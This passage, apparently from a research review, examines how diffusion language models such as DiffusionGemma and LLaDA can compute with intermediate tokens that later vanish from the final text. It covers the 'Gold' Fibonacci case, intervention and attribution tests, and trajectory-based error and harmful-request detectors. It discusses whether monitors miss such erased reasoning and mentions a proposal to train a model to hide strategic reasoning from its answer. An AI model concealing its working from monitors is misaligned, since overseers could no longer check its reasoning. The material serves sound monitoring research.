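In the clearest reported case of working that is absent from the final text, Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence, in which earlier terms determine each new one. They told it to write "Gold" in place of any number ending in 3, so the model could not print that number but still needed it to calculate later terms.

The constructed example below uses the ordinary Fibonacci sequence to show the pattern they observed.

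| Stage | Top predictions |
|---|---|
| Early | 1, 1, 2, 3, then unsettled |
| Middle | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 |
| Final | 1, 1, 2, Gold, 5, 8, 1Gold, 21, 34 |

The model first predicts the digit 3 and replaces it with "Gold" only after the later terms have settled. The 3 in 34 stays because it is not the last digit. DiffusionGemma completed the task only some of the time, but its successful runs often followed this pattern. In some failed runs, "Gold" reached second or third place among the predictions but never overtook the 3, which Engels and colleagues tentatively attributed to lock-in.

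They call the 3 "causally necessary" for getting the later terms right. Their evidence is the order in which the predictions appeared. They don't report removing or altering the 3 to see whether the later terms changed. One open problem they list is activation patching across denoising steps, which means copying internal values from one run into another to see what changes.

The claim is still plausible because the later terms depend on the value 3 under the task's rules, and the model predicted that value while working them out. Engels and colleagues add that Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's left-to-right models, cannot do the task without written reasoning, which suggests that a single pass is not enough to keep the numbers and the substitutions apart.

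But the model had other ways to reach the later terms. After 1 and 2, it could compute 5 as 1 + 2 + 2 without writing the 3 in between. It could also have read "Gold" as 3, since the prompt gives the number that the word replaces. In either case, the model might have written the visible 3 only because it appears in ordinary number sequences, and the 3 might have had no effect on the terms that follow.

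It is also unclear whether the 3 was ever on the canvas, because Engels and colleagues followed this run in the Summary view, which shows only predictions. The 3 may have influenced later steps as a committed token, through the self-conditioning vector, or both. An intervention that changed only the canvas could miss any influence through the vector.

It is also debatable how much the finished text hides. "Gold" always stands for 3 in this task, so anyone with the prompt can put the missing digits back. The text omits a step the model seems to have taken, but a reader can still check the answer. The test would be harder if "Gold" replaced both 3 and 7, because the word would no longer identify the digit.

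### A search for erased working

To find erased working, an analyst can start by searching a log of the top predictions for confident intermediate tokens that resemble nothing in the final text.

1. List every token that passed a confidence threshold, such as a probability of 0.5, at any step. Record its position, the steps at which it was above the threshold and what replaced it.
2. Remove tokens that match the final token at that position or at a nearby one.
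3. Remove tokens that are similar in meaning to those final tokens.
4. Read what remains next to the full canvas at the same steps. A token that was present while related text settled, and then disappeared, deserves attention.
5. Rerun the prompt with other random seeds and keep the cases that recur.

Steps 2 and 3 could reuse the categories and the ten-place window of the sorting experiment, but the search would then probably discard the "Gold" case. In the constructed sequence, the second "Gold" is a few places before the 3 of 34, so the filter would treat the erased 3 as a misplaced copy of that digit. The first "Gold" has a 2 and a 5 nearby, and digits tend to have similar embeddings. The filters therefore need exceptions for digits, names, negations and "yes" or "no", where a small change of token can change the meaning completely. For these, the analyst should compare each position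 only with its own final token.

Repeating the search over seeds helps to remove noise. If an irrelevant token has a 2 percent chance of passing the filters in any one run, the probability that it passes in at least 5 of 20 runs is about 1 in 26,000. But recurrence does not prove that a token mattered, since a model that begins every list with the same wrong guess will repeat it under every seed.

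The search works best on answers that fit on one canvas. In longer answers, the model may have worked something out on an earlier canvas, which stays in the final text, so the analyst would have to compare each token with the whole response.

### What the search would miss or mistake

A high threshold removes most of the noise, but it can also remove working that never ranked first. In the failed "Gold" runs, for example, the right word was among the model's candidates but was never the top one.

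Shifted text produces false alarms. If the model adds a twelve-word clause near the start of an answer, everything after it moves at least twelve places, and a ten-place window no longer matches the old words to their new positions. Hundreds of ordinary words could then look erased. Aligning the two texts first, as software does when it compares versions of a document, would remove most of these false alarms.

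Paraphrase can make a comparison of drafts report erasures that didn't happen or miss ones that did. If "the price went up by a fifth" becomes "a 20 percent increase", a strict text comparison will count the working as erased even though only the wording changed. A looser similarity test would recognize the paraphrase, but it might also match statements with opposite meanings and miss a real reversal. A person or a language model can judge such pairs better than embeddings can, but takes more time or compute per candidate.

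A search of the intermediate steps can't find working that never becomes a token. The network can calculate an intermediate value inside its layers, use it in the same pass and predict only the result. So even if the search finds nothing, the final text may still leave out steps.

### From a list of tokens to an account

An analyst with a good list of erased tokens still has to work out what each one did. Engels and colleagues would like software to write such accounts automatically, possibly from many runs of the same prompt. They would want it to report that the model first generates the digit 3 and then replaces it in the "Gold" task, and that it finds the squares before counting them in the squares task. These reports describe only the order of events, but a language model asked to summarize a log could easily add causal claims that the log doesn't support.

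No such system appears to have been published by early October 2026. The nearest step is a method for tracing a prediction back to the prompt. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, calculate how much each prompt token supports the model's answer at a given layer and denoising step. They first define a score F, based on the log-probability the network gives to the answer. They then compare the layer's activations with the prompt present, a, and with the prompt masked, a′, and compute

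(a − a′) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂a (a′ + α(a − a′)) dα

The integral averages the sensitivity of F along a straight line from a′ to a, and ⊙ multiplies each activation's average by the change in that activation. These products add up to the difference between F with the prompt and F without it.

In one test, a small model had to say whether a word had the same sense in two sentences, and it answered "Yes" far too often. Aswal and Hudelot checked whether this was because "Yes" and "No" answers drew on the prompt at different depths in the network. Both centred just above layer 7 of 24, which gave them evidence against that explanation without a more demanding experiment. In another test, which required chains of facts, support for the right option was concentrated on the facts in the correct chain.

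The method measures the prompt's contribution, so in this form it does not show whether an erased 3 contributed to a later term. An analyst could try masking the 3, instead of the prompt, in the baseline. Aswal and Hudelot present the method as a first check that takes little compute, to be run before causal tests. Their results come from a model adapted from GPT-2 medium, which is far smaller than DiffusionGemma.

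### Curiosity or warning

"Gold" can reasonably be treated as a curiosity, because it comes from an artificial prompt that makes the model print something other than the number it needs. In ordinary conversations, most of DiffusionGemma's confident intermediate tokens were guesses at the final text, and Engels and colleagues saw little sign of other reasoning between steps. They also found that a monitor reading the full written response, including the reasoning, could infer facts about the model's behaviour roughly as well for DiffusionGemma as for Gemma 4.

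The opposing argument is that one example is enough to show that the design lets a model use a token and then overwrite it, leaving a needed step out of its output. The monitoring result offers limited reassurance, because the responses in those tests covered many canvases and each finished canvas remains in the text. Engels and colleagues have not measured how well a monitor works when all the reasoning fits on one canvas, and they expect that future models may have much larger canvases.

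The two views differ mainly on frequency, which nobody appears to have measured. The closest available figure comes from Asaria and colleagues, who counted how often the sampler dropped a token it had accepted. The median was 2 per run and the average was 7.5, so a minority of runs account for most of the drops. These numbers describe revision in general, and most revisions may not involve any working. The count could also miss a case like "Gold", because the sampler can replace an accepted 3 with another accepted token without ever dropping the position.

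To estimate directly how often a model erases working, researchers would apply the search to a large sample of ordinary prompts and test each candidate by intervention. If they confirmed no cases in 800 prompts, the true rate would probably be below 0.4 percent, but only for working that the search can find. To learn how much the search misses, they need runs in which they already know that something was erased. Engels and colleagues propose training DiffusionGemma to reason strategically during the denoising steps and keep that reasoning out of its answer, which would provide such runs.

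## Testing whether an intermediate state mattered

The order of events in a log cannot show whether "5 + 7" helped produce "12", because the network may have derived both from the prompt.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same problem for ordinary written reasoning. Information can flow from the prompt to the answer either through the reasoning or directly. If it flows directly, the reasoning may look plausible and correlate strongly with the answer without having contributed to it. The paper calls reasoning necessary if disturbing it changes the answer. An analyst can apply the same standard to an intermediate state by changing it and letting the run continue.

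### How to run the test

1. At step t, save everything the model needs in order to continue: the canvas, any self-conditioning vectors, the step number (which sets the temperature) and any counters the sampler keeps.
2. Resume from this state several times with different random seeds and no other change.
3. Change one thing in the saved state, such as a single token, and resume with the same seeds and settings.
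4. Make a control change of the same size somewhere that should not matter, for example to an equally confident word in an unrelated sentence, and resume again.
5. Compare how often each version reaches the original answer.

Suppose the model reaches the original answer in 18 of 20 unchanged resumptions, 17 of 20 after the control change and 7 of 20 after the change of interest. The change of interest lowered the rate by 55 percentage points. The control change lowered it by 5, which estimates the effect of any disturbance of that size, so the token itself accounts for about 50. With 20 seeds, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 26 points either way, which is small enough to distinguish the effect from zero. Smaller effects need many more runs. For example, reliably detecting a drop from 85 to 75 percent would take about 250 runs of each version.

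The unchanged resumptions are needed because DiffusionGemma draws tokens at random, so a new seed alone can change the answer. A masked model that makes no random draws will finish every unchanged resumption identically, so the analyst has to repeat the test over many prompts instead.

An analyst can remove a token or replace it with a wrong one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of written chains of thought, distinguishes between these two tests. Removing a step tests whether the model needs it, while inserting an error tests whether the error constrains what the model writes next. An inserted error can also imply a particular wrong answer. If changing "5 + 7" to "5 + 8" moves the answer from 12 to 13, general disruption is unlikely to be the cause.

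A null result is harder to interpret because the network may restore the missing token from the prompt on its next pass, the self-conditioning vector may still reflect the token, or the answer may already be fixed. Before concluding that a token had no effect, the analyst should repeat the test at earlier steps, change the vector as well as the canvas, and hold the change for several steps.

The choice of step can decide the result. Zhou and colleagues steered models towards a topic, sentiment or style by strengthening the relevant features in their activations, either equally at every step or mainly in the steps where the attribute normally forms. Across seven tasks on four models, the second schedule gave a better balance between control and text quality. Their idealized analysis indicates how large the advantage can be. If every step is equally costly to disturb and a push works in proportion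 to how fast the attribute is forming, the best schedule moves the attribute further than the uniform one by a factor of

ρ = √(n · Σ s_b²)

where n is the number of blocks of steps and s_b is the share of the attribute's growth in block b. In MDLM's deepest monitored layer, 71 percent of the growth in topic features falls in the first of eight blocks. If the other seven blocks divide the rest evenly, ρ is about 2. An analyst who intervened only late in such a run might find no effect on the topic, although the earlier states had determined it.

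### Erasing a fifth of the filled positions

Lu timed when LLaDA's predictions settled and also interrupted the runs. At a chosen step, Lu remasked a random 20 percent of the positions the sampler had filled, let the model continue, and compared the final accuracy with that of the undisturbed run. Accuracy is the share of all blanks that end up with the original word. Lu then split the drop in accuracy between the remasked positions and the rest, averaging over all three runs.

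| Step of the remasking | Total loss | Loss at remasked positions | Loss at other positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.13 points | 0.16 | 2.96 |
| 15 to 18 (the peak) | 10.96 points | 10.92 | 0.03 |

At the peak, 99.7 percent of the loss is at the remasked positions, whereas at step 2 nearly all of it is at other positions. This suggests that words influence one another early in a run and hardly at all later. Only a few words are in place at step 2, so erasing one changes the context the network uses to fill in the others.

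The late result is much weaker evidence, because LLaDA's sampler never changes a committed token. When an analyst erases a word, only the other positions that are still blank can change, however strongly the filled positions are related to the erased one. With about nine blanks per passage and 32 steps, few or no blanks may have remained by steps 15 to 18. The sampler's rule would then guarantee a loss of almost zero at the other positions. The same experiment could give a different result on DiffusionGemma, where every position stays open to revision.

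The late peak may also have mechanical causes. Later in the run, 20 percent of the filled positions is a larger number of words, perhaps two of nine instead of one, and the model has fewer steps left to repair the damage. Some of Lu's variations fit the second explanation. The loss peaked at the last step of the run both with a 16-step schedule (step 15, counting from 0) and when Lu masked half of each passage (step 31). But with 30 percent of each passage masked, the loss peaked at step 10, and in the main experiment at least 13 steps remained after the peak. That should be plenty of time to refill two positions, so a shortage of steps can't explain every peak.

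A shortage of scheduled fills might explain the loss. A sampler that allocates its nine fills at the start of a run may have none left for a position that an analyst blanks at step 16, and that position would then stay blank and count as wrong. The size of the loss makes this plausible. If the remasked positions were a fifth of all the blanks, an overall loss of 10.92 points means a loss of about 55 points among them. That is more than Lu's calibration figures would allow, since they suggest that only about 44 percent of the blanks were right before remasking. Rounding up to whole positions may explain some of the difference, but few of the remasked positions can have ended up right. Remasking 40 percent lowered the score by 19.9 points, again about half the share remasked. By contrast, most of the positions that Frković and colleagues remasked on LLaDA got their old token back.

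The same shortage could explain the loss at step 2. The sampler might refill the erased position and then be one fill short, leaving another position blank, probably a hard one. One blank in nine positions is 11 percent. If the model would have filled that blank correctly 30 percent of the time, accuracy would fall by about 3.3 points, close to the 3.13 Lu measured.

An analyst could test this explanation by counting the positions still blank at the end, or by giving the sampler one extra fill for each erased position. Lu describes the results as sensitivity to a particular kind of remasking and does not claim to have identified a causal mechanism.

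### Changing the odds between letters

An analyst can intervene more subtly on DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors by altering the probabilities behind them without changing the most probable token. In one set of experiments on letter arithmetic, the prompt asked the model to pick any capital letter between A and W, write it, and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. Without intervention, the model consistently chose G and J.

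The experimenters captured the state partway through the run and added probability to a different first letter, but not enough to displace G from first place. They then measured how the probabilities at the second position changed, averaged over seeds. Most of the increase went to the letter three places after the one whose probability they had raised. In one example, extra probability on H switched the answer from J to K one step later, while G still ranked first. A monitor that read only the top predictions would have shown the answer changing but not why.

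The model could also respond to several added letters at once. The probabilities of all the matching answers rose together more often than chance would predict. If each of three answers were as likely to fall as to rise, all three would rise one time in eight.

Rotation is a natural candidate for the mechanism. If the network represents letters as points on a circle, moving three places along the alphabet is a turn of 3/26 of the circle. A rotation R acts on each part of a mixture separately:

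R(0.6·G + 0.4·H) = 0.6·R(G) + 0.4·R(H) = 0.6·J + 0.4·K

A single operation could therefore process all the candidates without separating them. Other operations, such as taking an absolute value, lack this property. If a network placed numbers along a line, an even mixture of −4 and 4 would average to 0, whose absolute value is 0 instead of 4. The same intervention showed no significant effect for absolute values or for multiplication, such as tripling a letter's position. This contrast fits the explanation, but the experiments measured only how the answers responded, so they did not establish that the network stores letters on a circle.

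Adding probability by hand shows that DiffusionGemma can compute with a second-ranked token, but not that it does so without intervention. To test that, the experimenters looked for a task in which a low-ranked candidate rises unaided, and found one in writing a palindrome made of whole words. In the first few steps, the canvas read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all." Another candidate, "All for one and one for all," started with almost no probability, gained steadily and replaced it. When the experimenters set a step after which the second candidate's tokens were removed from the probabilities, the switch did not happen.

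The state passed between steps therefore contributed to the outcome before the canvas showed any sign of the rival. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single prompt, and because a completion has little chance of winning if its probability is repeatedly deleted. It would be more informative to remove the rival at only one step and then let the model continue. If the rival recovered at once, the network must have been deriving it again from the prompt and the canvas; if it never recovered, the run had depended on the accumulated probability. In both experiments, a reader of the full list of candidates could have followed what happened, since the low-ranked tokens stood for ordinary letters and words.

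### Whether the model uses its written reasoning

DiffusionGemma can settle on an answer before it fills in the reasoning, so the researchers who ran the letter and palindrome experiments also tested how often the answer depends on the reasoning.

The researchers replaced a fraction of the reasoning positions on the canvas with random tokens, held those tokens in place at every step, and measured how often the answer changed. They averaged this flip rate over several fractions. As a baseline, they held the model's own reasoning in place the same way, to separate the effect of corrupting the text from the effect of freezing it. They also recorded the step at which the answer settled, taking the median over five seeds. Three language models rated each problem's difficulty from only the problem and its correct answer.

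The problems came from four families:

- puzzles with a tempting wrong answer
- counting tasks
- hard arithmetic
- chains in which the model has to compute something and then transform the result

Difficulty, flip rate and settling step were all positively correlated. Answers to easier problems settled early and usually did not change when the reasoning was damaged. The correlations are Spearman rank correlations, which compare only the order of the problems on each measure, so they do not show how much later the answers to harder problems settled.

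A further comparison used one run per problem and tracked the average entropy of the answer and of the reasoning at each step. Where random tokens rarely changed the answer, the answer became certain before the reasoning did. Where they often changed it, the answer stayed uncertain until the reasoning had settled. One would expect this order if the model computed the harder answers from its written reasoning, and wrote the reasoning for the easier ones after it already had the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that task difficulty also shapes the causal role of written reasoning, so the pattern may not be limited to diffusion models.

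The flip rate measures how fragile an answer is as well as how much it depends on the reasoning, and harder problems probably have more fragile answers. An answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.55 is more likely to flip after any disturbance than one at 0.99, whether or not the model used the reasoning to find it. DiffusionGemma starts every run from random tokens, but a canvas that still has many of them late in the run is unfamiliar input.

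Two controls would help distinguish fragility from dependence. An analyst could corrupt an equally long passage unrelated to the problem. If the answers to hard problems changed just as often, their dependence on the reasoning would be in doubt. The analyst could also insert a single wrong intermediate result and check whether the answer changes to the value that follows from it. In a problem that requires computing 6 × 7 + 5, changing 42 to 43 in the reasoning should change the answer from 47 to 48 if the answer depends on that result.

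### Attribution over the denoising steps

Testing every token on every prompt by intervention takes many runs, so analysts have looked for less compute-intensive ways to choose what to test. Aswal and Hudelot use one such method, Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients, to trace an answer back to the prompt. It averages the sensitivity of the score F over 12 points along a path between the activations with the prompt masked and those with it present.

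Measuring sensitivity at a single point can miss an activation's contribution. Suppose a score equals an activation x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. With the prompt, x is 2, and without it, x is 0. At x = 2, the sensitivity is zero because the score has stopped rising, so x appears not to matter. But removing the prompt would lower the score from 1 to 0. The average sensitivity between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in x gives the correct contribution of 1.

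Adding up the values at each position gives one contribution per token. If the answer's log-probability is −0.5 with the prompt and −3.0 without it, the contributions divide up a difference of 2.5. One fact in the prompt might contribute 1.6, another 1.1, and a misleading fact −0.4. The remaining 0.2 would come from canvas positions, because removing the prompt also changes the activations there.

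Both versions use the same canvas, so any influence that an erased token left on the surrounding words cancels out. Anything the prompt contributed in earlier steps also cancels out if the sampler has already turned it into committed tokens. The method shows which parts of the prompt support the answer at this step, given the current canvas.

Aswal and Hudelot applied it to ProsQA, a set of artificial logic questions, using DiffuGPT-M, a 355-million-parameter model that they trained further on the task. Each question lists facts such as "every jelpus is a tumpus" and asks which of two categories a character belongs to. A chain of two to five facts leads to the right category, and other facts are distractors. Of the 500 test answers, 286 were right and 69 named the wrong category. They left out the other 145, which were invalid.

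They measured how much of the support for the right category came from facts on the correct chain. Among the right answers, this share was 15.0 percentage points higher than the chain's share of the fact tokens. If the correct chain made up 30 percent of the fact tokens, it would account for 45 percent of the support. For random chains of the same size, the share of support averaged 2 points below their share of the fact tokens. Support was most concentrated on the correct chain early in the run and in the middle to upper layers, and it grew from the first link of the chain to the last.

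The wrong answers showed almost the same concentration, 13.8 points above chance, with no significant difference between the groups. The model seems to have drawn on the right facts in both cases, so its errors may come from how it combined them. This gives an analyst who blamed the distracting facts for wrong answers a reason to look for other causes before running resource-intensive interventions.

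The method's findings over time depend heavily on the choice of score. By default, F measures support for the tokens the model has committed so far, so there is nothing to attribute before the sampler commits any. In the word-sense task, 93 percent of examples had no measurable attribution at the first step. An analyst can instead score a fixed target text. Aswal and Hudelot tried both scores on a task where the model filled in a missing sentence of a story. When they scored the model's own words and pooled all the steps, attribution to the surrounding sentences had a correlation of only 0.013 with the quality of the result. When they scored the original sentence, the correlation was 0.197. They suspect it was higher partly because good outputs resemble the original sentence anyway.

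Sensitivity to the prompt, under either score, doesn't identify the computation that produced the answer, so interventions are still needed to confirm what the method suggests.

### Restoring one step at a time

Causal tracing works in the opposite direction from the interventions so far. An analyst damages the input until the model loses the right answer, then restores one piece of the original computation and checks whether the answer comes back. In left-to-right models, researchers use it to find the layers and positions where a model recalls a fact. Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TimeROME-DLM*, added the denoising step as a further dimension. For each fact, such as an author's birthplace, they ran the model three times:

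- In the clean run, they saved the activations at every layer and step.
- In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, here the author's name, at every step.
- In the patched run, they repeated the corruption but restored the clean activations at the subject's position, at one layer and one step k.

They then measured the effect on the right word o at each later step k′:

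TIE = log p(o, patched run) − log p(o, corrupted run)

TIE stands for temporal indirect effect. If the restoration raises the probability of the right word from 0.02 to 0.10, the effect is ln 5, or about 1.6. Averaging the effect over the later steps, with more weight on the nearest ones, gives a single number for each layer and step.

On LLaDA-8B-Base with eight denoising steps, restoring activations had the strongest effect at steps 1 and 2 (counting from 0) and in layers 8 to 19 of 32. LLaDA passes only its canvas from one step to the next, so activations restored at step k can affect later steps only by changing which tokens the sampler commits at that step. A large effect at steps 1 and 2 therefore implies that the tokens committed at those steps influenced later predictions of the answer.

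The map covers only eight facts, all about fictitious authors, and the measure favours earlier steps because a restoration at step 7 has no later step to affect, and by step 6 many of the tokens already on the canvas come from the corrupted run. Yao and colleagues also used the map to choose where to edit the model to make it forget certain facts. Editing at step 2 alone lowered the log-probability of those facts by 32, compared with 83 when the edit applied at every step, so recall does not depend on that step alone. The strong version of the edit also lowered the log-probability of facts the model was supposed to keep, from −34.8 to −89.1. A gentler version barely changed either set of facts. The edit works at the chosen layer, but this result doesn't show that the layer is specific to the target facts.

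Other tracing studies disagree about where in the network recall happens. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer, and little to the feed-forward or attention parts alone. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared four models, some masked and some left-to-right. It found an early site in all four at the last word of the subject, mainly in the feed-forward layers, and a late one at the answer's position, mainly in attention. Recall was more spread out in the masked models. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found that early feed-forward layers were involved in recall in LLaDA and Dream.

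The type of damage may explain part of the disagreement. *Factual Access States* replaces the subject with the model's mask token instead of adding random noise, because a masked model processes partly masked text throughout training and use. Noisy embeddings are unlike any input LLaDA normally receives, so some of the restored effect may be recovery from the unfamiliar input. For the same reason, the natural replacement in any test of an intermediate token is a mask in LLaDA and a random or plausible wrong token in DiffusionGemma.

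### A test for the "Gold" case

Engels and colleagues inferred from the order of the predictions that the 3 in the "Gold" task was necessary. An intervention could test this directly. In the constructed sequence 1, 1, 2, Gold, 5, 8, 1Gold, 21, 34, an analyst would stop a successful run when 3 is the top prediction for the fourth term and the later terms have not settled, then replace the 3 with a 2. If the model computes each term from the visible digits, it should continue with 4, 6, 10, 16 and 26.

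The analyst uses a 2 because none of the predicted terms then ends in 3, and each takes up as many positions as the term it replaces. With a 4, the sequence would continue with 6 and 10, and the 10 would need an extra position where the 8 had been. Lock-in might then keep the old terms in place even if the model was using the digit.

The change has to cover both the canvas and the self-conditioning vector. The analyst would put a 2 on the canvas, swap the probabilities of 2 and 3 at that position, and recompute the vector from the result. Changing each separately would show which one carries the influence. The network could produce the 3 again on its next pass, so one version of the test should hold the 2 in place until the later terms settle. As a control, the analyst would replace a word predicted with equal confidence in the introduction to the answer and hold the replacement for just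 as long.

| Result over 20 or more seeds | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The later terms often become 4, 6, 10, 16, 26, and never do so after the control change | The model calculates from the visible digit |
| The later terms stay correct, even when the change is early, held in place and made to both canvas and vector | The visible digit plays no detectable part, which counts against the claim |
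| Only the change to the vector alters the later terms | The influence passes through the vector, and the canvas token is incidental |
| The later terms become other wrong numbers, as they also do after the control change | The intervention disrupts the run in general, so the test is inconclusive |

If the model followed a false digit, that would show that it uses the 3, but not that the 3 is causally necessary. To test necessity, the analyst would put "Gold" in the fourth place from the start and keep the digit 3 out of both the canvas and the vector at that position. If the later terms still came out right, the model could get the value from the word or the prompt, so the visible 3 would be useful but not necessary. If the later terms were wrong much more often than after the control change, that would be good evidence that the 3 is necessary.

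The sequence should be unfamiliar, because a model may have memorized the Fibonacci numbers and continue them correctly even after the analyst changes a term. The same rule starting from 4 and 9 gives 4, 9, 13, 22, 35, 57, 92. If the analyst changes the hidden 13 to 11, a model that calculates from it should write 20, 31, 51 and 82.

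## Using trajectories to detect errors and unsafe output

Once trained, a detector needs only one run, while testing a single intermediate token by intervention can take dozens. The detector is a classifier trained on many recorded runs, some with good outputs and some with bad ones, to recognize patterns that tend to accompany the bad ones. It can use the words in the intermediate predictions, entropy curves that show the network's uncertainty at each position and step, or hidden states, which are the activations inside the network.

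A detector that reads the trajectory requires operators to save the intermediate steps during the run, so its evaluation should measure how much it improves on the same detector given only the final step or the final text. Published comparisons often don't measure this, because they compare a new detector that reads the trajectory with older ones that don't, which changes both the input and the method.

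In masked models, entropy at the final step may also be a poor baseline, because nearly every position is already filled by then and standard training does not score predictions at filled positions. A fairer baseline would mask each token of the finished answer in turn and have the network predict it again, which takes one extra pass per token.

### How wrong answers form

Chang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *TraceDet*, studied hallucinations, fluent answers that are factually wrong, in LLaDA and Dream. They describe three patterns:

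- The model wavers between a right and a wrong answer. Asked for the most common human blood type, it predicted a text full of "O" at step 16 but finally answered "A". The right answer is O.
- The model moves from one wrong answer to another. Asked for the lead actor of a BBC comedy, it predicted Hugh Mack at step 40, "Tom F" at step 43 and Tom Hardy at the end. The right answer is Warwick Davis.
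- The model keeps the same wrong answer throughout. Asked for the capital of the United States between 1785 and 1790, it predicted Philadelphia at steps 8, 31 and 59. The right answer is New York.

A detector that looks for changing words could catch the blood-type and actor errors, but the words in the Philadelphia run look as steady as those in a correct one. The probabilities might still show some uncertainty. TraceDet uses these probabilities, taking as input only the entropy at every position and step.

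TraceDet has two parts. An extractor gives each step a probability p of being kept, and a classifier then judges the answer from the kept steps. Nobody labels which steps matter, so the extractor has to learn this from the final verdicts. To stop it from keeping everything, training adds a penalty for each step,

p · ln(p/τ) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − τ))

where τ is the share of steps it should keep by default. The penalty is zero when p equals τ. With τ at 0.3, keeping a step with probability 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.79, so the extractor does this only for steps that improve the classification enough to make up for it.

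Chang and colleagues tested TraceDet on trivia questions (TriviaQA), questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA) and multiple-choice common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA). They report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. TraceDet averaged 72.0 percent on LLaDA and 80.8 percent on Dream, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

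The TraceDet abstract gives an average gain of 15.2 points, which seems to cover all the older detectors, including some that perform close to chance. Over the best of them, EigenScore, the gain is 8.8 points on LLaDA and 11.0 on Dream. EigenScore compares the hidden states of several answers to the same question, so it needs several runs, while TraceDet needs one.

### Deviation from the expected curve

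When a short answer sits on a long canvas, end-of-text markers fill most of the positions. Suppose an eight-token answer on a 128-position canvas contains one doubtful name with an entropy of 2.4, and the entropy at every other position is near zero. The average over the whole canvas is about 0.02, which hides the doubt. The average over the eight answer tokens is 0.3, and the maximum is 2.4.

*DynHD* (Qian, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes the markers first. It then records the mean entropy of the remaining tokens at each step, along with the highest entropy and the mean of the highest few. In its examples, these numbers fall smoothly when the answer is right and tend to stall or rise again near the end when it is wrong.

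How fast entropy should fall depends on the question. DynHD includes a small network that takes the question and the step number as input and predicts the three values for a correct answer. It is trained only on runs that ended correctly. A second network compares the predicted curve with the actual one and classifies the answer as right or wrong.

Two scores help train this second network. One adds up the distances between the curves, and the other, the rebound score, adds up the squares of any rises. If the highest entropy goes from 2.0 to 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9 while the reference goes from 2.0 to 1.1, 0.4 and 0.1, the distances add up to 0.9. The only rise is from 0.4 to 0.9, so the rebound score is 0.5², or 0.25. DynHD also learns how much weight to give each step.

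It averaged 84.2 on LLaDA, 12.2 points above TraceDet, and 84.3 on Dream, only 3.5 points above TraceDet. On Dream, TraceDet scored higher in two of the six combinations of dataset and length.

Much of DynHD's advantage comes from removing the end-of-text markers that pad the output. When Qian and colleagues left them in, DynHD's average fell to about 75 on LLaDA, only a few points above TraceDet, and to about 73 on Dream, well below TraceDet on that model. Giving all steps equal weight lowered the averages by only about 2 points. Removing padding has little to do with how the text changes across steps, and it might help a detector that used only the last step just as much.

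### The full record as a set of time series

TraceDet selects steps, and DynHD reduces each step to three numbers. In *DeMTS*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to keep the whole table of entropies, with a row for each position and a column for each step. They argue that errors can appear in the relations between tokens, for example when the model becomes certain of some words but stays uncertain of others, or when uncertainty about one word spreads to the words that depend on it.

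DeMTS first removes the general decline in entropy over a run. At each step, it subtracts the average over all positions and divides by the standard deviation. For example, entropies of 3.1, 3.1, 3.1 and 3.9 at an early step and 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 at a late step both become −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, so the last token stands out equally at both steps.

Position 12 may hold a name in one answer and a comma in the next, so positions can't serve directly as variables. DeMTS learns to distribute the tokens over 32 or 48 groups according to their entropy, hidden states and place in the text. It then models how the groups relate at each step and how each group changes over time. It gives the relations between groups little weight at first and more later, because early states are noisier. After 16 of 64 steps, these relations have a quarter of their full weight.

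| Average AUROC | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 63.2 | 69.8 |
| TraceDet | 72.0 | 80.8 |
| DynHD | 84.2 | 84.3 |
| DeMTS | 87.3 | 87.4 |

The 3-point gains of DeMTS over DynHD are uncertain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues drew their own test questions and used a different language model to label the answers, yet their scores for TraceDet and the older detectors match TraceDet's original table to the decimal. They probably copied those scores, in which case the last row comes from a different test. The test sets are also small. With 200 answers, half of them wrong, an AUROC of 85 has a margin of error of about 5 points. With DynHD's 300 answers, the margin is about 4 points.

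DeMTS also receives hidden states, which TraceDet does not use, so its score doesn't isolate the value of a fuller entropy record.

All three detectors lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of questions. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, TraceDet averaged 66.3, DynHD 72.9 and DeMTS 73.5. An operator without labelled answers from the intended use should expect scores closer to these.

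Even the best scores would produce many false alarms when errors are rare. A detector with an AUROC of 88 could catch 80 percent of wrong answers while flagging 20 percent of right ones. If 10 percent of answers were wrong, it would raise 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones per 1,000 answers.

### How much of this needs the trajectory

Neither DynHD nor DeMTS has a version that uses only the final step, so their results don't show how much the earlier steps contribute. Removing the part of DeMTS that tracks each group over time lowered its average by 4.4 points on LLaDA and 6.5 on Dream. But the reduced version still received every step, so these drops measure only the benefit of that tracking.

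Two findings suggest that a small part of the trajectory may be enough to detect errors. DynHD gave most of its weight to the last few steps in the case Qian and colleagues plotted, which was LLaDA on TriviaQA with 64 steps. *TRE* (July 2026) proposes a detector that needs no training and uses only the entropy of tokens as the sampler reveals them, with emphasis on the late steps. This detector did about as well as TraceDet or better.

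In a plain masked model, the sampler reveals each token once, so this amounts to one number per token, about as much data as an uncertainty score for a left-to-right model uses. The finished text doesn't contain these numbers, but they are far less data than the full table of entropies. An operator who only wants to flag doubtful answers might save just these numbers.

Neither DynHD nor DeMTS was compared with a separate language model that reads the question and the finished answer. On a trivia question, a larger model might recognize that Tom Hardy is the wrong actor without seeing any record of the run.

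### Hesitation as a sign of a hard case

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, directly compared using one denoising step with using many, on a different task. They trained probes on the hidden states of four LLaDA models to recognize harmful requests. One linear probe used only the last step, while another linear probe with the same number of parameters used the average over all steps.

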